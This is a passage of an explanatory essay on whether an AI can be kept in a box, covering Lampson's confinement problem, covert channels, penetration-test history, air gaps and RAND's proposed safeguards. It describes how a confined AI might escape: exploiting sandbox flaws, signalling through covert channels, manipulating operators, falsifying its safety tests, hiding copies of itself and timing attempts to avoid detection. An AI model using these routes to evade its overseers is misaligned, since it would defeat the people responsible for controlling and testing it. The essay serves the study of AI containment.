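# Can an AI be kept in a box? Computer insecurity, air gaps and the manipulation of operators

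## What it means to keep an AI in a box

An AI box is an arrangement meant to stop an artificial intelligence from affecting the world except through channels its operators chose. The operators are the people who run the confined AI, read its output or can change its confinement. In the simplest version, the AI runs on a single computer with no network connection, and a person types questions and reads the replies on a screen. The screen is the output channel, the permitted route for the AI's answers to reach people. Some writers say "containment" or "confinement" instead of "boxing". *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats all three terms as synonyms.

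Boxing limits what an AI can do without changing its aims. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021) reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's taxonomy of control methods, which classes boxing as a form of "capability control". Other forms include running the AI on inferior hardware and setting triggers that shut it down. The alternative to capability control is to shape the AI's motives so that it does not want to cause harm. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy writes that researchers generally agree that capability control is at best a temporary measure.

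### What a box is for

People want a box when they want to use or test an AI whose aims they do not trust. They would not need one for an AI they trusted, and they could leave an AI switched off if they were sure it was dangerous. The hard case is a new system that might be very useful but might be unsafe, and the obvious way to find out is to run it.

Babcock and colleagues explain why running an advanced AI could itself be risky. They start from a theory about "basic AI drives", according to which a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps itself running, improves itself and gathers resources. An advanced AI with badly chosen goals would then have reasons to falsify its own safety tests, hide dormant copies of itself in the built-in software of devices, and break into computers on the internet. The theory may be wrong, but Babcock and colleagues say it would still be useful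 as an upper bound on how hard the problem could get.

Babcock and colleagues hold that a box has to protect the tests as well as the outside world, since operators learn nothing from a test that the AI can tamper with. They therefore do not think it is enough to unplug the machine from the internet, because the test results, the monitoring software and the hardware would still be exposed to an AI already running there. They want containment as a temporary measure while developers work on sturdier properties, such as learning what people value or not resisting correction. Based on experience with software, they think developers are very unlikely to get these right on the first try.

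### Some terms from computer security

A *sandbox* is a software environment that limits what a program can reach on a machine or network. A phone app that cannot open the photo album until the owner taps "allow" is running in one. The *Sandbox* entry in the security glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, adds that a sandboxed program usually has no access to the file system or the network. A *virtual machine* is a program that imitates a computer, with its own operating system, disk and memory, and runs on a real one. Someone who runs Windows inside an app on a Mac is using a virtual machine. An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a machine and others. A family that keeps its tax records on an old laptop with the wireless card taken out, and carries files to it on a USB stick, has made an air gap.

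Sandboxes and virtual machines are software, and software has mistakes. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its rules forbid, as when a web shop accepts an order for minus one television and pays the customer the price. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the system's maintainers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to fix it. The *attack surface* is all the points at which an attacker can send something to a system or act on it. For a house, it would include the doors, windows and letter box.

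A *covert channel* is a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. For example, a teenager might leave the bedroom blind half down to let a friend know that the parents are out. Course slides from the University of Texas at Austin distinguish this from a side channel, where information leaks without anyone meaning to send it. In their example, an outsider who counts pizza deliveries to the Pentagon can guess that something is keeping the staff at work.

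*Social engineering* means getting past a defence by deceiving or persuading the people who run it. A familiar example is a caller who claims to be from a bank's fraud department and asks for the code the customer has just received by text message. This can work even if the software has no flaws.

### Keeping intruders out and keeping a program in

A company that runs an advanced AI may have three security jobs, which people often confuse. It has to keep intruders out of its computers. If it does not trust the AI, it also has to keep the AI inside them. Finally, it has to stop anyone from stealing the AI's files, above all the weights, which are the tables of numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run a copy of the AI.

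The defender needs to know which of these jobs a measure is for, because success at one may do little for the others. Guards and encrypted disks can protect the weights from thieves while the AI remains free to send email, and a tight sandbox does not stop an employee from walking out with the weights on a drive. The jobs do overlap somewhat. If an AI sent its own weights to a computer elsewhere, that would be both an escape and a theft, and a cap on outgoing data would help against both.

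Confining an AI differs from most computer security because the adversary starts inside the machine with permission to run code. An ordinary intruder starts outside, and much of the work of a break-in is getting the target machine to run the intruder's instructions. A confined AI already has processor time and memory and can make requests of the operating system, and its operators cannot take all of this away without switching it off. Passwords and firewalls that check what comes in do little to keep it in. The attack surface that matters is every service the machine provides to the AI.

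Failures of confinement are harder to notice than ordinary program errors. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) points out that a program that does its job badly gives its user wrong outputs, which are evidence for a complaint, while a program that leaks confidential data generally leaves no sign of the leak.

### Lampson's confinement problem

The three-page note by Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, separates the jobs much as above. He thought designers already knew well enough how to guard data against unauthorised access. He found protecting a proprietary program from its own users interesting but not his concern, so the note deals with the remaining job, confinement.

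In Lampson's scenario, a customer gives confidential data, perhaps a full set of accounts for a tax calculation, to a program called the service. The service returns a result to the customer, and its owner gets a copy of the bill. Lampson asked how the customer could be sure that nothing else about the accounts reached the owner.

The service can leak data crudely, by storing it until the service's owner next calls the program or by writing it into a file that the owner can read. It can also leak data more subtly through the bill. If the owner will accept any whole number of cents from 1 to 1,024, the choice of amount can carry ten bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which is plenty to encode the customer's income bracket. Lampson thought that restrictions on the form of the bill could reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more.

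The service can even signal through the load it puts on the machine. It alternates between heavy calculation and heavy use of the disk, and a program belonging to the owner, running on the same computer, reads the pattern from the changes in performance. This channel is noisy, but information theory provides codes that make it reliable as long as the service has any effect on performance. A smaller effect means the message takes longer to send.

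Lampson sorted such routes into storage that the service can write to and others can read, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the system, which are "not intended for information transfer at all". The last category made the note famous.

Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close every channel. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical", since even a request for the disk or a turn on the processor involves the supervisor, the core of the operating system. A workable rule lets the program call a supervisor that the customer trusts, and requires any untrusted program it calls to be confined too. The rule also requires *masking*, which means that the caller determines everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer works out the bill from the owner's published prices, and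 the owner accepts or refuses it, as firms do with purchase orders. To mask the system load, the supervisor slows the service down or generates spurious disk traffic until the load matches what the customer specified.

Lampson believed all this might be feasible but inefficient, and suggested limiting the capacity of the covert channels as a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage. He also conceded that nobody was likely to find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. Lipner was more pessimistic in a 1975 reply, quoted in lecture slides from Portland State University (2007). He wrote that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel "seems to impose a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

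Masking does not carry over well to a capable AI, because operators cannot compute its answers for themselves the way a customer can compute a bill. If they could, they would not need the AI. They therefore have to release each answer more or less as the AI composed it. Lampson wanted to stop secrets from reaching an accomplice, but the keepers of an AI also have to worry about how an answer affects the person who reads it.

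Limiting capacity may also provide less safety than it seems to. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) starts from the classical guarantee that the owner can learn at most the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. An ordinary program has no reason to use those few bits for the most damaging fact in the data, but a program that can reason about consequences may do so. If the sender and receiver share enough background to know which fact matters, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan, a single bit can do most of the harm. Schroeder de Witt argues that limiting capacity limits harm only if the sender is not strategic, the sender and receiver lack that shared background, or the remaining capacity is too small for even the most damaging fact.

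This argument is conceptual rather than experimental, and it assumes a cooperating receiver outside the box. An AI whose only contact is an honest operator has no such receiver unless it can recruit one.

### From confined programs to confined AIs

The idea of confining a superhuman AI goes back at least to the 1980s, when Eric Drexler, an engineer known for work on nanotechnology, argued that people could surround such machines with rules or physical barriers and then safely examine and use their results. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described this view in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and rejected it, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One day for the masters would then give the prisoner about 2,700 years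 to think up "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release.

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shifted attention from the hardware to the person at the terminal. In a short dialogue he wrote, one speaker proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the original programmers. The other replies that securing the box makes no difference, because "Humans are not secure". To support this claim, Yudkowsky played the AI in text chats with volunteers who played its "gatekeeper". He announced the first two sessions on a mailing list in *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002). He described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

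Other researchers narrowed the output channel with a design called an "oracle", a confined AI that can only answer questions. According to the abstract of *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, oracles are strictly safer than general AIs but still not particularly safe, because people can fall for traps and social engineering or come to depend on the machine.

Earlier proposals for boxing an AI had mostly been about what gets out. The philosopher David Chalmers also wanted to control what gets in, because an AI that knew enough about human psychology could work out how to get itself released. In a talk in October 2009, summarised in the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed four rules: create the AI in a simulated world, provide no "red pills" (the way out of the simulation in the film *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slowly. Training a present-day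 language model breaks the rule against external input, because the model learns from an enormous body of human writing.

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011, in a journal issue dated 2012) connected this discussion to Lampson's. It defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol that might delay harm from the AI while people benefited from it. Yampolskiy's later essay, *The AI containment problem*, applies Lampson's categories to AI. A text terminal is a legitimate channel, and a processor's cooling fan becomes a covert one if the AI can vary its speed to send Morse code. Yampolskiy thought long-term confinement unlikely and hoped to give researchers a little more time.

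### The dispute

Some people think no box will hold. They argue that human attackers already get into well-defended computers, and that a defender can prevent this only through correctness (the system has no exploitable flaw), isolation (the attacker has no path to it) or obscurity (the attacker does not know what to attack). They add that even an isolated machine has operators, whom a cleverer AI could persuade to release it. Their opponents answer that a box need not be perfect, and that careful engineering with several different barriers can confine the AIs people actually need to test well enough. A third group objects that a secure box would allow so little output that nobody would have a reason to build it.

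Whether an AI can be kept in a box depends largely on three factual questions: whether anyone can make a computer free of exploitable flaws, whether an isolated machine stays isolated while people use it, and whether an AI can manipulate its operators through the answers they read.

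## The argument that computers cannot be secured and that isolation leaves the operators exposed

The case against boxing joins a claim that security practitioners make about computers to one that AI theorists make about people. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Skilled people who have enough time get into almost any computer system in real use.
2. An AI capable enough to need a box would be at least as good at this as they are. It would also be faster and more patient.
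3. A box made of software is a computer system in real use, so the AI will find a flaw in it and get out.
4. The operators cannot rely on the AI's ignorance of the box, because it can study the box from inside. They cannot count on having removed every flaw, because hardly anyone ever manages that. All they can do is cut the machine off from everything else.
5. People still have to run the isolated machine and read its answers, or there would be no point in switching it on. Those people are now the way out, and a cleverer AI can deceive or persuade them.
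6. Therefore no box will hold a sufficiently clever AI that tries to leave.

The argument applies even to an AI that thinks like a person but much faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", and the prisoner in his example of a locked house had a mind of this kind.

### What penetration testers have found

In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system has people try to break into it to find out whether they can. Roger Schell, a US Air Force officer, took part in a series of these tests on military and commercial computers and described the results in *Computer Security* (Schell, 1979). The testers, called a "tiger team", started as ordinary users with permission to see a small part of the information on a machine and tried to reach the rest. They found serious weaknesses within hours or days in every test that Schell joined.

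Some of the flaws were embarrassing. On an IBM machine that held confidential procurement records, the team asked for the password file by name and the computer printed it, leaving no trace of the request. A General Electric system at the Pentagon left a copy of its passwords in memory, where any user could print it. A government organisation then worked hard to fix essentially the same system for intelligence work. The team got around the fixes and found that a user could also reach classified data on other computers in the network. When a military command chose the system too, its supporters said it would be secure because the contract required it. The testers found so many deep flaws that they judged it "insecurable".

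The team also broke into Multics, a Honeywell operating system with the best security design they had met. Multics checked whether a user's request was allowed and then carried it out, but the user could change the request between the two steps. This is like a bank clerk approving a withdrawal slip for $10 and handing it back to the customer, who adds two zeros before taking it to the cashier. The team used their access to plant a *trap door*, a few hidden instructions that skip the security checks, in the manufacturer's master copy. It took up fewer than 10 instructions out of 100,000. Honeywell could not find it even after learning that it existed and how it worked, and unwittingly shipped it to every customer. Multics had also kept a protected record of the break-in, but the team edited it to remove their tracks. Honeywell later corrected every flaw the team had reported, but the team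 got in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced.

These tests resemble the AI case more than most break-ins do, because the team, like a confined AI, started inside the machine. The edited record is a problem for operators who plan to rely on logs to check whether an AI has misbehaved.

Schell concluded that finding and patching holes is a poor way to secure a computer. The designer has to find every hole, because an attacker needs only one. Trying every possible program to see which ones break the security would take longer than the sun will last. New testers tended to find new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Attackers can also practise on another copy of the system, where nobody is watching.

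*How much does cybersecurity reduce AI risk* (2022) is a debate on the forum LessWrong. A computer scientist who posts as Darmani opened it by writing that "unhackable systems are very possible" and asking how much they would help. A user called jbash, who had worked full time in security for about 25 years, replied that skilled testers with a reasonable amount of time and no artificial restrictions almost always reach whatever goal the owner sets them. By default, that goal is full administrative control of all or nearly all of the organisation's systems. Jbash thought that improvements over the previous decade or two had raised the cost of a break-in, but that the chance of success was "still close to one" for anyone willing to pay.

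Jbash also expected to be able to take over almost any machine in working use, given weeks or months and the ability to run commands on it. A professional penetration tester would be quicker. Often the attacker does not need a flaw in the software, because someone has left a password in an unprotected file or given a program more access than it needs.

This is strong testimony but not a survey. Jbash gave no figures. Schell's examples involve only a few kinds of computer, and three of them ran versions of the same operating system. Still, the two accounts agree closely despite being more than forty years apart, and both come from people who had done the work.

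### What a faster attacker does to layered defences

According to Jbash, human attackers are limited by time, expertise and motivation. A capable AI would presumably have more of each. AI agents have already shown this expertise. The evaluation group METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents taking a security test the month before had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

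Darmani objected that breaking one program no longer gives an attacker the whole machine, because modern systems have several layers of defence. One example was SELinux, a set of controls for the Linux operating system that can restrict even a program with administrator rights. Jbash replied that people mean two things by layers, and that both work badly against an AI.

Some layers of defence are meant to delay an attacker. A burglar who has climbed the garden wall still has to get through the front door, and meanwhile a neighbour may call the police. This helps only if the attacker needs longer at each barrier than the defender needs to respond. An AI that works much faster than people do could get through the last barrier before anyone has read the first alert. Even a detector that missed nothing would not solve this problem, because any response takes time.

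Other layers are backups, each meant to stop the attacker completely so that a flaw in one is not fatal. At least one layer has to hold, and Jbash expected an AI with a superhuman ability to find bugs to get through them all. The layers may also be less redundant than they seem. SELinux, for example, is part of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw can defeat both SELinux and the ordinary permissions. Jbash believed from experience that there are always zero-days in the kernel.

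Jbash added that an attacker who was faster than people, but no better at finding bugs, could probably defeat these defences.

Jbash was sceptical of the obvious remedy, which is to have machines respond to attacks automatically. Vendors had been selling automated response for ages without making it work, and attackers can often turn it to their own ends. To keep up with an AI as clever as a person but faster, a defence would have to be just as clever and fast, and such a system "isn't available until after you need it".

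That objection has weakened since 2022, because defenders now have capable AI too. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, describes how the company connects its detection systems to limited automatic responses "at machine speed" while people keep the decisions with the largest consequences. OpenAI also uses its models to look for ways into its own systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2018) had expected AI to help defence more than attack, because defence suffered more from its reliance on people. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, also see benefits for defenders, such as finding flaws earlier. But they warn, in a statement quoted in Schneier's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months.

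This reply works less well for a box than for a company network. A company can defend itself with the best AI it can buy, but the AI in the box, being new and untested, may itself be the best there is. Its operators then have to guard it with a weaker model or a copy of the one they do not trust.

### Obscurity

In 2008 the security researcher Joanna Rutkowska divided the methods of preventing intrusion into correctness, isolation and obscurity. She meant them as ways to stop an attacker's code from running at all, so each is harder to use against an AI that is already running.

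Rutkowska mostly used "obscurity" to mean randomisation. Many operating systems load a program at a different place in memory each time. Any flaw in the program remains, but it is harder to exploit because an intruder does not know which memory address to target.

This works best against someone who has to guess from a distance. An AI inside the machine may be able to take measurements, try something and adjust. *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a proposal for Guillotine, a hypervisor designed to hold dangerous AIs. A hypervisor is the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Guillotine's designers expect a rogue AI to try to examine the hypervisor and the hardware underneath. If a model was trained on much of the internet, its training data probably also included the manuals, and perhaps the source code, of any common operating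 system.

Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 19th-century principle that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The operators of an AI would be wise to assume likewise that it knows how its box is designed. But how much the AI can learn depends on what they let it do. A language model that only produces text cannot probe its machine the way one with a command line can.

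### Correctness

If the software had no exploitable flaws, it would not matter what the AI knew about it. Rutkowska objected that nobody had the tools to show that a given program was correct. She guessed that better programming languages and automatic checkers might eliminate programming mistakes in the distant future, and mentioned that some people thought it would take 50 years. She did not think these tools would eliminate design mistakes.

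A computer program can do exactly what its specification requires and still let an attacker through, if the people who wrote the specification overlooked something. Tax law can fail in the same way. Schneier, in *The Coming AI Hackers*, treats loopholes as vulnerabilities and describes how companies have avoided US tax by combining Irish and Dutch subsidiaries. He cites estimates that US companies avoided nearly $200 billion in 2017. This works even when everyone applies the rules correctly, because the rules permit it.

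A specification can also leave out how the hardware behaves. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits change in neighbouring rows it never wrote to. Darmani cited several programs with mathematical proofs of security but acknowledged that none of the proofs covers this attack. Jbash pointed out that the adversary "is not required to ignore Rowhammer" just because the designers could not model it.

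Verified programs exist but are rare, in large part because they are expensive to build. JBlack, a contributor to the debate, guessed that careful methods take 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary ones. With about 30 million software developers in the world, building everything that way would cost trillions of dollars a year, while software failures cause losses of perhaps tens of billions. According to Jbash, a careful company needs at least twice as long to produce its first version, by which time a careless competitor may have most of the market, and buyers cannot easily tell which product is safer.

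### How the number of parts affects the odds

A simple calculation shows why size makes correctness so hard. Suppose that a box has 1,000 parts, such as the routines of its operating system, and that each part is 99.9% likely to be free of exploitable flaws. The chance that all of them are free of flaws is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

With 10,000 parts of the same quality, the chance is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045, or about 0.005%. To get the chance back to 99%, the builders would have to make each part about 99.9999% reliable, which means about one bad part in a million.

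The 99.9% is only for illustration, and the calculation makes several assumptions that favour the attacker:

- **Flaws are independent.** In practice the same programmers and tools produce many of the parts, so flaws probably cluster. For the same average quality, that makes a completely clean system more likely than the formula says.
- **The AI can reach every flaw.** A mistake in the code for a printer does not matter if the box has no printer and nobody has loaded the code.
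- **The AI finds every flaw and can use it.** Suppose that it manages this with only one flaw in ten. The chance that a box of 10,000 parts holds then rises from 0.005% to 37%.
- **One flaw is enough.** If the AI has to break three separate layers of 1,000 parts each, the chance that at least one layer is flawless is about 75%, provided the layers really are independent.

The third assumption matters a great deal because the same box could be fairly safe with a mediocre attacker inside and almost useless with an excellent one. Its record with weaker AIs would therefore be poor evidence of how well it would contain a stronger one. The layers help only if each has few parts. Three layers of 10,000 parts each would have about a 0.014% chance of containing the AI.

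### Isolation, and the people it leaves

Isolation is meant to contain the damage from flaws, on the assumption that there will be some. Rutkowska wrote about isolation within a computer, where the system keeps programs apart so that an attacker who takes over one cannot affect the others. In an ordinary computer, the kernel enforces this separation. The kernels of Windows, Linux and the Mac were large and could include hundreds of drivers from other companies, and a bug in any of these could let an attacker bypass the separation. She hoped that a thin hypervisor could enforce it better, but asked how anyone would know that the hypervisor had no bugs.

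Isolation by software therefore depends on the correctness of the isolating software. Keeping that software small helps but doesn't remove the problem. An air gap avoids this problem, at least in principle, because a program that takes over the whole machine still has no cable or radio link to use. Radio noise, heat and other covert channels might get around the gap, but the argument doesn't depend on them. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* supposes that the box has robust software and a physical enclosure that lets nothing in or out. The risk of social engineering would then come mostly from the channels that the researchers open themselves.

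Bostrom reached the same point. He expected an AI to get out of its box eventually, because "Human beings are not secure systems", a remark quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*

Schell had described a version of this problem for military computers. The Air Force could avoid trusting a computer's software by putting the machine and all its users behind guards, dogs and fences, and giving every user clearance to see everything on it. A flaw in the computer then could not reveal a secret to anyone not cleared to see it. But many more people needed clearance, which made it more likely that one of them would be untrustworthy. Someone also had to check the output by hand before it could leave at a lower classification, and Schell thought this reviewer had little chance of noticing secrets a program had hidden in it.

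The operators of a boxed AI are in the reviewer's position, but they face more than the dishonest people and hidden data that worried Schell. An AI that understands its readers might also get an honest person to let it out, for example by giving a false diagnosis of a fault or supplying a useful program that does something else as well. The argument so far establishes only that people are the remaining route, and experiments on persuasion are needed to find out how well AIs can use it.

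An old joke takes isolation to its limit with "three golden rules" of computer security, which are never to own a computer, turn it on or use it. An air-gapped AI that somebody consults breaks all three. People usually credit the rules to Robert Morris, a cryptographer who worked on the Unix operating system and later became chief scientist of the National Security Agency's computer security centre, but the attribution is uncertain. Kendal (2017), in *Quotation attribution for 'golden rules of computer security'*, asked Morris's son, the computer scientist Robert Tappan Morris, because a book cited by Wikipedia seemed to credit the son instead. He replied that the rules were not his. He could easily believe that his father had devised them, but did not know.

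### Whether the conclusion follows

The weakest step is the inference from "testers usually get in" to "the AI will get out". The record covers systems that people built to be useful, cheap and early to market. Jbash's own account of the software business explains much of that record even if secure computers are possible, because testers will rarely encounter very high security if customers rarely pay for it.

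Schell's tests provide some of the best evidence for the argument, but he did not accept its conclusion about computers. He presented the tests as a reason to build a *security kernel*, a small piece of software and hardware that controls all access to information and that designers can check against a mathematical model. The rest of the system could then be full of bugs or even trap doors without endangering the secrets. He thought reliable internal security was "neither easy nor impossible" to develop.

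A box for an AI could be more like Schell's kernel than a company network. A company has old machines, forgotten accounts and staff who click on links, and an attacker can choose the weakest of them. Jbash stressed that attackers go around whatever they cannot break. An AI in a small, purpose-built box has no way around and must break the box itself. Schell said that a typical kernel had ten to twenty routines. If each part has a 99.9% chance of being flawless, there is a 98% chance that twenty parts are all flawless, compared with 0.005% for 10,000. A kernel's routines may be harder to get right than ordinary ones, but there are far fewer of them.

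In the 2022 debate, a contributor called jimrandomh made a similar distinction. He thought nobody was close to making the whole internet able to withstand a superintelligence, and that the useful work was in narrower settings, such as test environments with a small interface. He expected even this work only to gain time. In the slides *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock states the engineer's view more bluntly: "Vulns aren't magic". Babcock accepts that future AIs may discover new vulnerabilities, but thinks designers can identify the types of flaw and their consequences in advance, and limit the damage.

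People who doubt boxing can reply that this shows only that a secure box is possible, and that the burden of proof should be on whoever wants to switch the AI on. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, makes this argument about control in general, noting that nobody has formally established that people can control an artificial general intelligence. Schell similarly warned that the lack of any known break-in does not demonstrate security. His example was the Germans, who trusted their Enigma cipher throughout the Second World War while the British were reading it. A small box that no human tester had broken might still contain a flaw that only a better attacker could find.

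The record of break-ins is good evidence against putting a capable AI in an ordinary sandbox on an ordinary network, but much weaker evidence about a small box built for the purpose, because testers have had few such systems to attack. The argument also has no definition of "sufficiently clever". An AI could be well worth testing and still be unable to find the one flaw in a small kernel. Pablo Villalobos, another contributor to the debate, thought that "any hope" of containing an AI with bad aims required much better computer security, but that this would not be enough because the AI could still manipulate people.

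## The argument that confinement can be made good enough

In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* (2025), Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, a US policy research organisation, propose that people could build reliable safeguards even against a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any human. This challenges an assumption behind the case against boxing, that a clever enough AI can get past anything people build. The researchers call their proposal a hypothesis that still needs testing. They accept that perfect containment may never exist, and want safeguards that make an attack take a lot of time and resources and give people a good chance of noticing it.

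### Limits that cleverness does not remove

Vermeer and Heitzenrater look for problems that stay hard however clever the attacker is. They find candidates in computational complexity, information theory and the difficulty of acting on the physical world.

A lock that opens only to a random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all, which is hundreds of times the age of the universe. Intelligence does not help with this kind of guessing, because a random key has no pattern to find.

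Information theory limits what anyone can learn from a signal. If somebody burns a letter that nobody else has read, and nothing else depends on its contents, no amount of thought will recover the text. There are also physical limits, since a program cannot plug in a network cable unless it controls a motor or finds a person willing to do it.

The first kind of limit may be less useful than it looks. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that complexity theory mostly describes how the running time of general methods grows as problems get larger. A particular problem may have a regularity that makes it easy. For example, finding the shortest route through a thousand towns is very hard in general, but trivial if the towns lie along one road. Similarly, an attacker does not have to guess a cipher's key if the cipher has a mathematical weakness, and nobody has proved that the problems behind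 the most widely used ciphers are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because many people have tried and failed to solve them, but an AI that was better at mathematics might succeed.

### Security as cost and the chance of detection

Vermeer and Heitzenrater want people to treat a superintelligence as security engineers treat any other attacker. Engineers start with *primitives*, basic building blocks such as ciphers. *Protocols* set out how the blocks work together, and *practices* are the habits that keep a protocol usable, such as changing keys regularly. A *threat model* describes what the attacker can do. A family's threat model might include a burglar with a crowbar but not one with a tank, so a front door that withstands a crowbar could be good enough even though it wouldn't stop a tank.

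The threat model is the hardest part to write for an AI that does not exist yet. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, there is no clear consensus even on which abilities could let an AI escape human control. If the engineers underestimate the AI's abilities, their calculations will be correct only for a weaker attacker than the one they have to confine.

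Detection matters because a confined AI can try to escape more than once. Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If nobody notices the failures, the AI can keep trying and will almost certainly get out in the end. Now suppose that the operators notice 10% of attempts in time and switch the AI off for good when they do. The AI's total chance of escape is then

1% ÷ (1% + 10%) ≈ 9%.

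If the operators catch half of all attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. The barrier is no stronger in either case, but the AI gets fewer tries at it.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the calculation favors the defenders. A clever AI would try its least detectable plan first, and it can do much of its planning without triggering a detector. It may also finish before the operators can act. But the calculation leaves out deterrence. An AI that expects the operators to catch it may decide not to try.

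Making attacks require more computing power or time could work unusually well against a boxed AI. A criminal gang can rent or steal more computing power, but a boxed AI has only the processors and time that its operators give it, at least until it gets out. If they run it for an hour and then wipe the machine, an attack that needs two hours will fail unless the AI has found somewhere to save its progress.

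### Alice, Bob and AIvan

Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with a story about two people, Alice and Bob, who want to send each other a message. An AI called AIvan wants to intercept it. AIvan begins with the ability to find keys stored on a computer and ends with the ability to invent new physics. Alice and Bob add defences as it gets stronger:

1. AIvan can discover stored keys, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. Breaking into their networked computers then no longer gives AIvan what it needs.
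2. They put their equipment inside Faraday shielding, a conducting enclosure that blocks radio waves. An offline device still gives off faint radio signals, and this stops an adversary who can pick them up.
3. They switch to post-quantum algorithms, which are ciphers designed to withstand quantum computers. These answer an adversary with enough computing power of the right kind to break older ciphers.
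4. AIvan can invent new physics, so they use a *one-time pad* made from true randomness. Its secrecy does not depend on any calculation being too hard for AIvan.

A one-time pad is a list of random letters that Alice and Bob share in advance. Alice treats each letter of her message as a number from 0 (A) to 25 (Z) and adds the matching letter of the pad, starting again at A when she passes Z. If her message is STAY and the pad is MBQH, she first adds S (18) and M (12) to get 30, which becomes 4 after starting again, so the first letter of the coded message is E. The whole message becomes EUQF. Bob subtracts the pad and gets STAY.

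AIvan could try all 456,976 possible four-letter pads. MBQH turns EUQF back into STAY, but ZJMB turns it into FLEE, and there is exactly one pad for every other string of four letters too. All the pads were equally likely, so AIvan ends up with a list of every possible message and no new reason to prefer any of them. In symbols,

P(message | coded message) = P(message).

Seeing the coded message doesn't change AIvan's odds. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved this in the 1940s, and the result holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

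The guarantee holds only if the pad is random, secret and as long as the message, and Alice and Bob use it only once. American codebreakers read parts of many Soviet messages from the 1940s because the Soviet Union had issued some pages of its pads twice. Alice and Bob also need a safe way to share the pad. Even then, AIvan can see that they sent a message, when they sent it and roughly how long it was.

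A one-time pad does not prevent tampering either. If AIvan guesses that EUQF means STAY and can replace the message on its way to Bob, it can send RMUL without having the pad, and Bob will read FLEE. Alice and Bob can add a check that reveals tampering, but it uses up more secret key.

New physics could also get around the pad without contradicting Shannon's proof, because the proof assumes that the pad is random and secret. AIvan could read the pad if it found a way to see through the shielding, and the pad would not be random if AIvan found a pattern in the process that produced the "true randomness".

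AIvan could also try to trick Alice or Bob, which is why Vermeer and Heitzenrater call people "side channels". But they do not think persuasion is certain to work, and each attempt might give AIvan away. Alice and Bob could also split a secret among several people or require several approvals. The RAND report concludes that such measures can reduce AIvan's prospects to "a vanishingly small chance of success". The phrase appears in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an Effective Altruism Forum commentary by Otto, who asks "Can it?" and is not sure.

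### From a secret message to a program in use

Alice and Bob trust each other and want to keep AIvan, an AI, out of their conversation, whereas the operators of a boxed AI are talking to AIvan. Encryption can hide the AI's answer from outsiders in transit, but the operators have to decrypt it to read it, and decryption doesn't make a manipulative answer any less manipulative.

The RAND report also addresses a different problem. Otto distinguishes between containing an AI at the source, as a box does, and containing it when it tries to do harm. The report is about the second, specifically how to protect American infrastructure from attack by a superintelligence. If that protection worked, it would help against any dangerous AI, including one that a criminal had released on purpose, whereas a box helps only if the people who have the AI choose to use one.

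Some of the RAND methods also apply to a box. The operators can lock its settings with a random key kept offline, which the AI will not guess however clever it is. They can also split the key among several people so that no one can change the settings alone. These methods protect the settings but not the output channel, through which the AI's answers leave the box.

Cryptography might also protect the machine the AI runs on. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer calculate with data it cannot read. In 2010 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed running an untrusted AI this way. Everything the AI produced would be scrambled until somebody with the key unscrambled it, so the AI could not write a working attack on the software around it. This comes much closer to giving boxes the provable security that a one-time pad gives messages. It would be extremely slow, though, and the AI could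 still manipulate the person who read its unscrambled answer.

A newer approach checks what the AI asks to do instead of trying to hide anything. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes how to prove that the software between an AI and its tools enforces its safety rules for every action the AI could request. The proof assumes nothing about the AI's ability or aims, so a cleverer AI does not weaken it. Such a proof could cover a rule about deleting files, but it is hard to see how it could cover a rule against misleading people who read the AI's output, because nobody knows how to write that rule precisely enough.

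The parallel with Alice and Bob is therefore a good guide to the parts of a box that the AI should never touch, but not to the output that people read.

### A container for testing

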